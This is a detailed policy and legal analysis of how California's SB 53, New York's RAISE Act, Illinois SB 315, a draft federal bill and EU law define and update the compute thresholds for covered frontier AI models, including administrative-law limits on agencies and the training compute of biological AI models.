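Earlier drafts of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed that power and a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns. They replaced the Attorney General's power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, the agency that oversees the state's own IT projects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* confirms that the legislature must now adopt any update.

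The legislature delegated less authority in SB 53 than in SB 1047, which is a little surprising because much less depends on which models SB 53 covers. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down, pay for yearly audits and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk. A first violation that caused harm could have cost 10% of the price of the model's training compute, which is at least $10 million for any model above the cost threshold. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so wrongly covering a model would do less damage.

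### The annual review

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, recommending "whether and how" to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers with ample resources.

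These aims differ from SB 1047's. That bill required the agency to cover models that pose a significant risk, which suggests a fixed level of danger, while SB 53 is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day. If the leading training runs grow a hundredfold, a department that follows SB 53's wording will recommend a higher threshold, even if the models no longer covered are as dangerous as before.

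The department has to take five factors into account:

- similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, with an instruction to align with federal definitions
- comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a developer can know whether the law will cover it, ideally before training starts
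- how simple it is to work that out
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three factors closely match the criteria in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and they favour compute over capability tests, which nobody can run until the model exists. Only the first factor mentions risk, and only to identify which outside thresholds the department should compare. No factor covers how dangerous the covered models are, but the department could still consider that under its general duty to assess developments relevant to the law's purposes, which include preventing catastrophic harm.

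The review does not cover the term "foundation model", which the law limits to models that are trained on broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. If the department concluded that a specialised model was dangerous, lowering the compute threshold would not bring that model under the law. The legislature would have to change the definition of "foundation model", which the department need not discuss in its annual report.

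### What the department may recommend

The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form until 1 June 2026, with separate fields for the three definitions. It may publish the comments with the commenters' names, but its page for the review does not include any. In August 2026, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's tracker of agency reports, listed deadlines up to 2039 but no filed report. The department's recommendations were therefore not yet public.

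Based on public estimates, it has little reason to raise the threshold now. Few known models have passed 10^26 operations, and Kumar and Manning's method would currently set the threshold at about half that. Keeping 10^26 would also match the other state laws and avoid new work for companies.

The department may lack the information to say much more than that. SB 53's transparency reports must state a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute, and developers below the threshold report nothing. In the EU, by contrast, developers must notify the Commission about models above 10^25. California would have to rely on outside estimates, voluntary comments or the Commission to find out how many models lie between the two thresholds.

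The review does not guarantee that the law stays current, because the legislature does not have to debate the report, let alone act on it. Some lawyers still expect a good deal from the review. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve" and presents the report as the remedy if rising compute brings in too many developers. *From Veto to Victory*, by the law firm BCLP, goes too far in concluding that the review "ensures" that the regulation stays current.

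Even if the legislature cooperates, a recommended change would take about a year to come into force. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. On the same calendar, a change that the department recommends in January 2027 would apply from January 2028, 19 months after the comment period ended. If the largest training runs grow 5x a year, they will be about 13 times larger at the end of those 19 months than at the start. If training becomes 3x more efficient each year, reaching a given capability will take less than a fifth of the compute it took at the start.

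### New York: broad rulemaking around a fixed number

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition based mainly on cost. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the original text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The duties applied to companies that had spent over $100 million training such models.

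Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repealed and replaced the original article. The act now follows California's definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the test for a large developer is now $500 million in revenue.

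New York differs from California in who administers the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the law, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad. But a power to implement a statute does not normally include a power to change a number in its definitions. The office can probably settle open questions, such as whether synthetic data counts toward the total, as the Commission does through its guidelines, but changing the 10^26 threshold would almost certainly take an act of the legislature.

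New York also shows that a legislature can revise a definition quickly. Its legislature replaced this definition within about nine months of passing it, before any company had to comply. Political agreement, rather than new evidence about AI, led to the revision. The revision removed the clause on distilled models, the part of the definition best suited to catching capable models below the threshold.

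### Illinois: recommendations "if any"

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's threshold of 10^26, counts the same stages of training and has the same revenue test for large developers. The state's House of Representatives voted 110 to 0 for the bill, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

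The state's emergency management agency must send a yearly report to the legislature and the governor, starting by 1 January 2029. The report covers safety incidents, relevant developments and "recommended updates to this Act, if any". Its scope is wider than that of California's review, because the agency may propose changes to any part of the law, including the meaning of "foundation model". But the duty is weaker, because the agency can leave the definitions out of its report, has no list of factors to consider, and doesn't have to report until two years after California's first report is due.

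An earlier Illinois bill, SB 3312, followed California's review more closely. It would have directed the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to review the definitions and recommend updates (BillTrack50, *IL SB3312*, 2026). The bill went to a committee in February 2026, and the legislature passed SB 315 instead.

Illinois and New York require large frontier developers to keep a current statement about their ownership and business on file with the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. These filings, a source of information that California lacks, will show officials which large companies consider themselves covered, but not which smaller companies are close to the threshold.

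### The draft Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum finds an important difference in coverage. Under the draft, a "frontier developer" would need more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. A company that had raised $2 billion from investors and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations could therefore have no federal duties if it had not yet started selling the model.

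The draft combines recommendations with rulemaking. By January 2028, and every year after that, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI systems, would recommend whether to update the main definitions. The Secretary of Commerce could make rules to implement the law, including criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial" enough that the developer has to publish a new report. As described, the rulemaking power does not cover the 10^26 threshold, which only Congress could change.

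DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the Secretary would appoint the center's director. The official who writes the rules would therefore choose the one who recommends new definitions. This could help them work together, but it makes the recommendations less independent of the administration.

The draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois most, though it is open to argument whether the ban covers duties that apply when a company releases a model. During those years, states could not make up for an outdated federal definition. If training became 3x more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations at the start would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. Bullock (2026),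 in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but considers it harmful on balance because of its effect on state laws.

The table lists the arrangements roughly by how much power the updater has.

| Arrangement | What officials can do about the definition | Who can change the 10^26 threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Set and update all technical conditions | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
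| SB 1047 | Reset both compute thresholds every year | State agency, with a board's approval | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Recommend updates yearly and write implementing rules | Congress | Discussion draft |
| New York's RAISE Act | Write implementing rules | Probably only the legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Recommend updates to three definitions yearly | The legislature | In force; first report due by January 2027 |
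| Illinois SB 315 | Recommend updates yearly from 2029, if any | The legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Aligning California with a federal definition

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, in its recommendations, to "align with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation" as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^27, the department would normally have to recommend 10^27, but California's threshold would stay at 10^26 until the legislature voted to change it.

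The condition about purposes gives the department some discretion, though the wording favours the federal definition unless the department finds a conflict. Suppose Congress passed the $50 million revenue test but dropped the restriction on state laws. Adopting that test would exempt frontier developers with little revenue, which SB 53 currently requires to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. The department could argue that this exemption defeats the purpose of a law on catastrophic risk. It could also reason that the exemption is harmless, because few companies that small can pay for 10^26 operations.

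Only a definition in a federal law or regulation triggers the instruction. The department must consider federal guidance and international standards, but it does not have to follow them. Discussion drafts and voluntary agreements between companies and the White House have no effect. The department does not have to consider the EU's threshold of 10^25, which is neither federal nor an international standard, but it could treat the threshold as general evidence.

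Alignment would spare companies checking each model against several definitions, but it would also copy any federal mistake into California's law. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act as drafted, the instruction would matter little for the first three years, because California probably could not enforce most of SB 53 then.

### Rules compared with recommendations

The usual argument for agency rules is that agencies can update them faster than legislatures can amend a law. The history of computer export controls supports this, since a waiting period imposed by Congress slowed the updates. SB 1047 would have required an agency to revise its numbers every year, with no new bill needed. A legislature that depends on recommendations has to find time for the subject, hold hearings and get the governor's signature.

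But an agency with the power to update a threshold may not use it. The Commerce Department kept the 10^26 threshold for as long as Executive Order 14110 was in force, and the European Commission has kept 10^25 despite its duty to update it. New York's legislature acted faster than either. A deadline may therefore matter as much as the choice of institution. SB 1047 set one, but the old thresholds would have stayed in force if the agency had missed it.

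When an agency can only recommend changes, the decision stays with legislators, whom voters can remove. This matters most when the question is what the law is for. Raising the threshold to follow the most advanced models and lowering it to follow a dangerous capability are both reasonable, and an engineer at the Department of Technology has no special authority to choose between them. Once the legislature has chosen, working out the new threshold is mostly technical, and an agency is better placed to do it. SB 1047 came closer than SB 53 does to dividing the work this way, although SB 1047's cost condition partly undermined the division.

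Legislatures are most likely to ignore recommendations to cover more models. Companies that want a higher threshold have the money and the motive to ask for one, as computer exporters did in the 1990s. Opponents of SB 53 obtained a higher revenue threshold and the removal of the Attorney General's power, and New York dropped its clause on distilled models. A lower threshold would benefit the possible victims of a future accident or attack, but they don't know who they are. An agency faces the same lobbying, but a statute can require it to act and to give reasons. The California legislature doesn't have to vote on a recommendation to lower the threshold, even if it receives one every January.

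## Legal limits and safeguards on the power to redefine

If Congress gave a federal agency the power to update the definition of a covered model, each update would have to go through a slow procedure, and companies could challenge it in court. State agencies follow their own states' administrative law, so most of these limits would matter only under a future federal statute.

### How long a federal rule takes

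The Administrative Procedure Act sets the default procedure. An agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gives the public time to comment. It then responds to the comments and publishes a final rule. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

Rules with large economic effects also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that weighs their costs and benefits and consults other agencies. The review typically adds several months. A new definition of covered models could be hard to assess this way, because its main benefit would be a lower chance of a rare disaster.

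Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates from several agencies that range from six months to over four years. The Food and Drug Administration estimates its average at 3.5 years and the Department of Transportation at 1.5 years, though a small change to a definition might take less time. The table shows how much would change in the meantime if the largest training runs keep growing 5x a year and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling 3x a year.

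| Length of rulemaking | Growth of the largest training run | Compute needed for a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2x | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 1.5 years | 11x | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 3.5 years | 280x | 2.1 × 10^24 |

Developers release models much faster than a rulemaking can be completed. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 48 new models above 10^25 operations in 2028. At that rate, about 72 would be released during an 18-month rulemaking. Even six months, the shortest estimate for a rulemaking, is longer than the gap between xAI's releases of Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July.

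An agency can avoid some of this delay by putting a formula in its rule, as the January 2025 export rule did by tying its threshold to the most advanced open model. A formula handles steady growth in compute well, but it doesn't help if developers find a new method that the formula doesn't measure.

### Skipping the procedure

An agency can skip the comment period, the waiting period or both for "good cause", if the usual steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In October 2023, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait for an interim rule that banned sales of certain advanced AI chips to China.

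Van Arsdale and Frazier give an older example that is closer to the AI problem. For decades, an agency used the exception to set weekly limits on the volume of certain farm products, because it couldn't predict the market and the weather more than a month ahead. An AI regulator could similarly argue that it can't predict next month's models. But each farm limit lasted only a week, and a court might be less willing to accept that argument for a definition that imposes duties for years.

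Congress can solve this more reliably by writing a faster procedure into the statute. It can shorten the comment period, set a deadline for the final rule or exempt the rule from White House review. It can also authorise interim final rules, which take effect first and receive comments afterwards. A deadline alone doesn't give the agency good cause to skip the usual steps, but it might if the agency couldn't meet it otherwise.

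Faster procedures have a drawback, because companies and researchers often know things about training methods that the agency doesn't. An agency that takes comments only after a rule is in force may learn about a mistake after developers have spent money complying.

### Who decides what a statute means

A company can challenge a new definition by arguing that the agency misread its statute. Under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, U.S. courts previously had to accept an agency's reading if the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable, even if they preferred another one. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts now decide for themselves which reading is best, and give an agency's view weight only as far as they find it persuasive.

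Congress can still leave a choice to the agency by expressly directing it to define a term, by directing it to "fill up the details" of a programme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The court then checks that the agency stayed within its discretion and used it reasonably.

In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. They counted a case as a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court rejected the rule for another reason.

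| What the court found | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The statute was ambiguous, and the court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 |
| All cases | 91 | 52 |

Agencies won 57% of the cases, compared with 77% under *Chevron* in a 2017 study that Goodwin and Holm cite. They won 89% of the cases in which courts found that Congress had given the agency discretion. This supports the advice to write an explicit updating power into a statute. But the wording may matter less than the 89% figure suggests, because a judge who already favours the agency may be quicker to find that it has discretion.

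The US Justice Department is also fairly optimistic. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports the department's claim that appellate courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes since 2024. The department has an interest in saying this because it defends agencies in court.

An agency can still lose a court case over a numerical limit it has set. In October 2026 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group critical of regulation, reported that a federal appeals court had recently ruled against the Federal Reserve, refusing to defer to its 21-cent cap on the fees that shops pay when customers use debit cards. The Fed had set the cap when *Chevron* still applied. An earlier Supreme Court decision in the same dispute had let newer businesses challenge old rules, so a start-up founded in 2032 could challenge a definition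 of covered models that an agency had adopted in 2028.

### The small electric motor

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses a dispute about electric motors to explain the effect of *Loper Bright*. Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, the Department of Energy must set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". According to Midpage's summary of the case, *National Electrical Manufacturers Ass'n v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the definition covers general-purpose, single-speed induction motors built in certain frame sizes under a 1987 industry standard, and sets no maximum power.

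In 2010 the department issued standards for motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, the trade body behind the 1987 standard, sued, arguing that the definition clearly excluded all motors above 1 horsepower and some smaller ones.

In *National Electrical Manufacturers Ass'n v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one. Applying *Chevron*, the majority found that the statute was unclear about whether motors between 1 and 3 horsepower were "small", and that the department's interpretation was reasonable. Under *Chevron*, the court didn't have to decide whether the association's reading was better.

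A court that heard a similar case today would have to decide whether the Act lets the department define small electric motors. The Act requires the department to set standards and testing requirements for these motors, but doesn't explicitly require it to define them. The department could argue that Congress implied this power, since nobody can set standards for a product without knowing what it is. If the court disagreed, it would choose whichever of the two definitions fits the statute better. The department might still win, but its definition would have to be the best reading of the statute, not merely a reasonable one. The 2010 rule is probably safer than a new one, because *Loper Bright* left earlier rulings under *Chevron* in place as precedents.

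The same problem would arise if Congress passed a law that described "frontier models" in general terms and told an agency only to enforce it. If the agency then set a compute threshold, a developer could argue that its model was not at the frontier, just as the manufacturers argued that a 2-horsepower motor was not small.

### Delegating a definition that evolves

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to legislate, but it may let an agency fill in the details of a law if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

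In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would have to make all the relevant policy decisions itself. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to tighten the nondelegation doctrine in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). By six votes to three, it upheld a fund that makes phone companies pay for services in rural and poor areas. The statute describes these services as an "evolving level" that the commission must set periodically as technology advances. Opponents said this let the commission redefine the programme as it wished. The majority replied that a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would have gone out of date long ago. The commission could change which services it supported, but they had to be essential, widely used and affordable.

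Congress could follow the same pattern for AI by letting an agency change the definition of a covered model as technology advances, as long as the statute fixes the definition's purpose. A numerical limit on the agency would be less useful. The Court rejected the argument that Congress must cap the amount an agency can raise, pointing out that a cap of $5 trillion would hardly restrict the commission. A law that let an agency choose any compute threshold between 10^20 and 10^30 would similarly do little to restrict the agency.

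The ruling also supports the use of outside expertise. The Court allowed a private company to calculate how much money the fund needs because the commission makes the final decision. An AI agency could probably ask an outside testing organisation to propose benchmarks on the same basis. A statute that made an industry body's definition binding without a decision by the agency would be much riskier.

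According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the US Supreme Court seems to be losing interest in reviving the nondelegation doctrine, probably because *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine address the same concerns.

### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Congress can still grant such power, but the doctrine affects how courts read a vague statute. Deciding which AI models need a licence could well be important enough to trigger the doctrine.

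The major questions doctrine has looked weaker since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Six justices held that the law didn't authorise tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. The other three interpreted the statute in the ordinary way.

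The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed to. He notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the three who relied on it, now regards it as part of ordinary interpretation. But he doesn't expect the Court to abandon it openly, and a lower court can still apply it to an AI rule.

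The three justices found it telling that no president had used the 1977 law for tariffs in about half a century. An agency that uses only compute thresholds for ten years and then switches to another criterion would face a similar objection. Using each part of an updating power early, at least on a small scale, would be safer. The justices also said that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, so an agency can't count on a sudden AI danger to excuse a vague legal basis.

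### From a compute number to a capability test

Suppose a federal law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations "or another number of operations that the Secretary sets by rule". A few years later, developers need only 10^24 operations to train models that help beginners make pathogens. The Secretary keeps the number at 10^26 but adds a rule that the law also covers any model that scores above 80% on a government test of this ability.

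A developer that sued would probably win. In the motor case, the word "small" was open to interpretation and the department chose a figure it could cover, but a "number of operations" can't mean a score on a biology test. *Chevron* would not have saved the rule either, because it applied only to ambiguous statutes. This case would belong with the 19 in which the court found the statute clear, of which agencies won only four.

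The Secretary could instead lower the number to 10^24. The power clearly allows this, so a developer would have to challenge the Secretary's reasons, for example by pointing to the many harmless models the new threshold covers. Using 10^24 only as a filter, and exempting models that do badly on the test, would also need a legal basis, because a power to set a number doesn't obviously include a power to grant exemptions.

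Congress could give the agency more discretion by copying the wording of Executive Order 14110, which told the Secretary of Commerce to set the "technical conditions" for coverage. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law with this wording, under which the agency uses a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new and economically important kind of model that needs little compute. A capability test fits the phrase "technical conditions" fairly well, but a court that dislikes regulation might find such a broad phrase too unclear to support so large an expansion.

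A narrow power may therefore fail because it doesn't include the new measure, and a broad one because it doesn't mention the measure clearly enough. Congress can avoid both problems for capability tests by naming them in the statute. But it can't name a measure that nobody has thought of yet, so some risk remains.

### Essential elements in EU law

The main limit on delegation in the EU is Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend only that law's "non-essential elements". The law must also state the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The EU's Court of Justice has held that elements are essential if they require political choices that belong to the legislature. In 2012 it annulled rules on sea patrols partly because they gave border guards powers to stop ships and detain people,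 a decision the court considered the legislature's to make.

Changing the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations fits easily within Article 290, because the threshold only creates a presumption and the Act itself contains the underlying condition that a model has high-impact capabilities. Extending the rules to specialised models that are not general-purpose would be very different, because it would change which kind of technology the law regulates.

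EU law limits the delegation of power to define covered models more strictly than American law does. Congress could probably let an agency write the whole definition of a frontier model, as long as the statute gave enough guidance, but the European Parliament and the Council probably couldn't let the Commission define a general-purpose model from scratch.

### Three objections to updating powers

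Arnold and Bernardo discuss three objections to letting an agency update the definition of covered models, perhaps the most important part of an AI law. They also discuss a remedy for each objection.

Companies worry that a definition might change suddenly, which would make it hard to plan a training run or meet their obligations. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at regular intervals, with a fixed procedure and timetable. A transition period would also help. For example, a new threshold could apply only to training that starts at least 90 days after the agency publishes it. But a dangerous model may appear the week after a scheduled review, so Arnold and Bernardo also want the agency to have enough staff to act between reviews.

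Legislators worry that an agency might apply a law against extreme risks to ordinary chatbots, or increase the number of covered models a hundredfold. Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause, a sentence in the statute that limits what updates may do. One of their examples restricts updates to models that are the most advanced so far in at least one domain or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. Without the second criterion, the agency would have to stop regulating older models that were still dangerous.

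Another example requires the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes" pose little or no material risk. Under this wording, a model that nobody yet understands stays covered, because the regulator can't be confident that its risk is low.

A purpose clause also protects the agency in court, because it provides the kind of guidance that the nondelegation doctrine requires and makes the agency's authority clearer if a company raises the major questions doctrine. But a developer could also use the clause to sue, arguing that its model doesn't "substantially" increase any risk, and the agency would then have to prove in court what it could otherwise have decided itself. A clause with a few plain aims would be easier to defend than one with a dozen conditions.

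The remaining objection is that agencies may not know enough about AI to update a definition well. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that the statute name a competent body to make the updates, give it money and access to data and experts, and list the evidence it must consider. They were writing about California, but the problem is similar in Washington.

Congress might want the body that updates the definition to be independent of the White House, so that a president can't change the definition to favour a particular company. That independence has become harder to secure. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026), the Court expanded presidential control over independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Requiring the body to publish expert advice and explain any departure from it would still make political interference easier to see.

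### Exemptions and tiers

Legislators often argue about a threshold because it burdens one group, such as start-ups. Arnold and Bernardo point out that moving the threshold is often a poor way to help that group, because it changes the law for everyone else. Suppose a university and a large company each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10^26 to exempt the university would also exempt the company.

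A carve-out exempts a group from the law completely. Besides small businesses, Arnold and Bernardo mention developers of open models and organisations that provide social services cheaply or for free. They would let the regulator narrow the carve-out for open models later, but only with strong evidence. The regulator might have to show that such models add to a specific risk, that milder measures wouldn't be enough, and that the new restriction goes no further than necessary.

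Tiers keep the group under the law but reduce its duties. A small developer might have to report its model but not pay for the same evaluations as a large one. Tiers are usually better than a carve-out if the regulator needs to know which models exist. They can also have a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for expensive duties, which the EU's current notification rules don't allow.

A law can also let the regulator exempt individual models after release. According to Arnold and Bernardo, the drafters have to decide whether the developer must prove its case or the exemption is automatic unless somebody objects. The drafters also have to choose who decides (the developer, an outside auditor or the regulator), whether the exemption is permanent or temporary, and whether it depends on a formula or an overall judgement. For models that might help with weapons, a temporary exemption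 approved by the regulator seems safest, since people may find new ways to misuse a model long after its release.

### Keeping numbers out of statutes

In *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models* (2025), Melissa Hopkins, a lawyer at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, advises legislators to keep FLOP and parameter counts out of statutes if they can. She would put these numbers in regulations, because agencies can update them "fairly quickly".

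Agencies can usually change a number faster than Congress can, but the Department of Transportation's average of 1.5 years is not quick by the standards of AI. The advice also leaves coverage uncertain at first. If a statute covers "the most advanced models" and leaves the number to an agency, nobody knows exactly which models it covers until the agency finishes its first rule. A number in the statute applies from the first day, and because training runs differ so much in size, most developers can tell at once whether their models exceed it.

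A number in a statute is also harder to challenge in court. A company can sue an agency for misreading its powers or skipping a required step, but these arguments don't work against a number that Congress chose.

A statute can avoid most of this problem by setting a default number and explicitly allowing an agency to replace it. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 both used this method. An agency can still leave the default in place for years, so the statute also needs a deadline for reviewing it.

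### A sample clause

The following invented clause combines these safeguards.

> A covered model is any AI model that a developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Secretary of Commerce sets a different test. The Secretary may by rule change this number, or add or substitute a test of measured capability or another technical measure that tracks the risk of mass casualties more closely. The test must aim to cover the most advanced models and any other model that substantially increases that risk. It must exclude models that the Secretary confidently believes pose little such risk. Each January, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation shall publish its advice and evidence, for which it shall receive $20 million a year. The Secretary shall decide by 30 June and give reasons. A new test applies to models whose training starts at least 90 days after the Secretary publishes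 it. If a grave danger cannot wait, the Secretary may issue an interim rule that applies at once, including to existing models. The Secretary shall then take comments, and the interim rule ends after 12 months. Developers with yearly revenue below $50 million need only notify the Secretary of their covered models and share safety test results. Six months after releasing a model, any developer may request a two-year exemption for it, and the Secretary shall answer within 60 days.

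Paragraph 1 gives developers a definite number from the start, and the law still works if the Secretary does nothing. Paragraph 2 explicitly mentions capability tests, so the Secretary in the earlier example could add the pathogen test without relying on an ambiguous phrase. Its last words allow for measures that don't exist yet, and a company would be most likely to challenge those words under the major questions doctrine.

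Paragraph 3, the purpose clause, covers both new models with unknown abilities and older ones with known dangers, and it stops the Secretary from extending the law to ordinary chatbots. Paragraph 4 names the adviser and funds its work, but leaves the decision to the Secretary. Its six-month deadline is tight because it matches the shortest of the agencies' own estimates. Congress would probably also have to shorten the comment period and exempt these rules from White House review.

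Paragraph 5 protects training runs that developers have already started, except in emergencies. Under the 12-month limit, the Secretary must go through the full procedure if the danger lasts. Paragraph 6 spares small developers most of the cost while keeping their models visible to the regulator. It also lets the Secretary exempt a model that has proved harmless without raising the threshold for all the others.

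## Biological models defined by their training data

Developers train biological AI models mainly on biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, to do biological tasks. Training one takes much less compute than training a leading chatbot, and no known biological model comes near the threshold of 10^26 operations that the sample clause starts from. Yet some researchers fear that future versions could help somebody design a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature.

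### What the models do

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and a protein is a string of about 20 kinds of amino acid. Developers can therefore train models on both with much the same methods they use for text. Epoch AI's 2024 survey, *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, lists the main uses of these models, including predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, designing new proteins and finding the parts of a genome that regulate genes.

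Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, is a model of DNA from all domains of life. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*).

Much of this work is for medicine. Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues used a DNA model to design a small set of new antimicrobial peptides, 97% of which showed activity in tests (*Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, 2026).

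The same skills could do harm. Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that a chatbot might help more people attempt a biological attack, while a biological model might make an attack far more destructive. Researchers disagree about how close today's models are to this. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) finds that, with current models, designing a transmissible agent is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin et al. (2025) think that current biological tools are unlikely to raise the real-world risk, while other researchers expect AI to help attackers significantly. A definition written now is therefore mostly a precaution against later models.

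### How large they are

Public figures for the largest biological models come from several places. Epoch AI's survey puts xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model, at 6 × 10^23 operations, and Hopkins gives 10^24 for the largest version of ESM3. For the other two models in the table, the rule of thumb gives an estimate. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026):

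6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The largest EDEN model has 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion training tokens, which makes about 1.6 × 10^24.

| Model | First published | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6% | 0.6% |
| ESM3, largest version | 2024 | 10^24 | 10% | 1% |
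| Evo 2 | 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | 2.2% |
| EDEN, largest version | 2026 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16% | 1.6% |

Evo 2 is still the largest of these models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from February 2026, covers 1,196 models and puts the largest at around 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about a hundredth of that used for the leading general models. But only a small share of the 1,196 have compute estimates, and Epoch AI knows little about the models drug companies build in-house.

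In 2024 Epoch AI found that the training compute of biological models had grown 8 to 10 times a year over six years, but its later analysis found that growth had slowed. Had the earlier rate continued from Evo 2, a biological model would have crossed a general threshold of 10^25 FLOP by early 2026.

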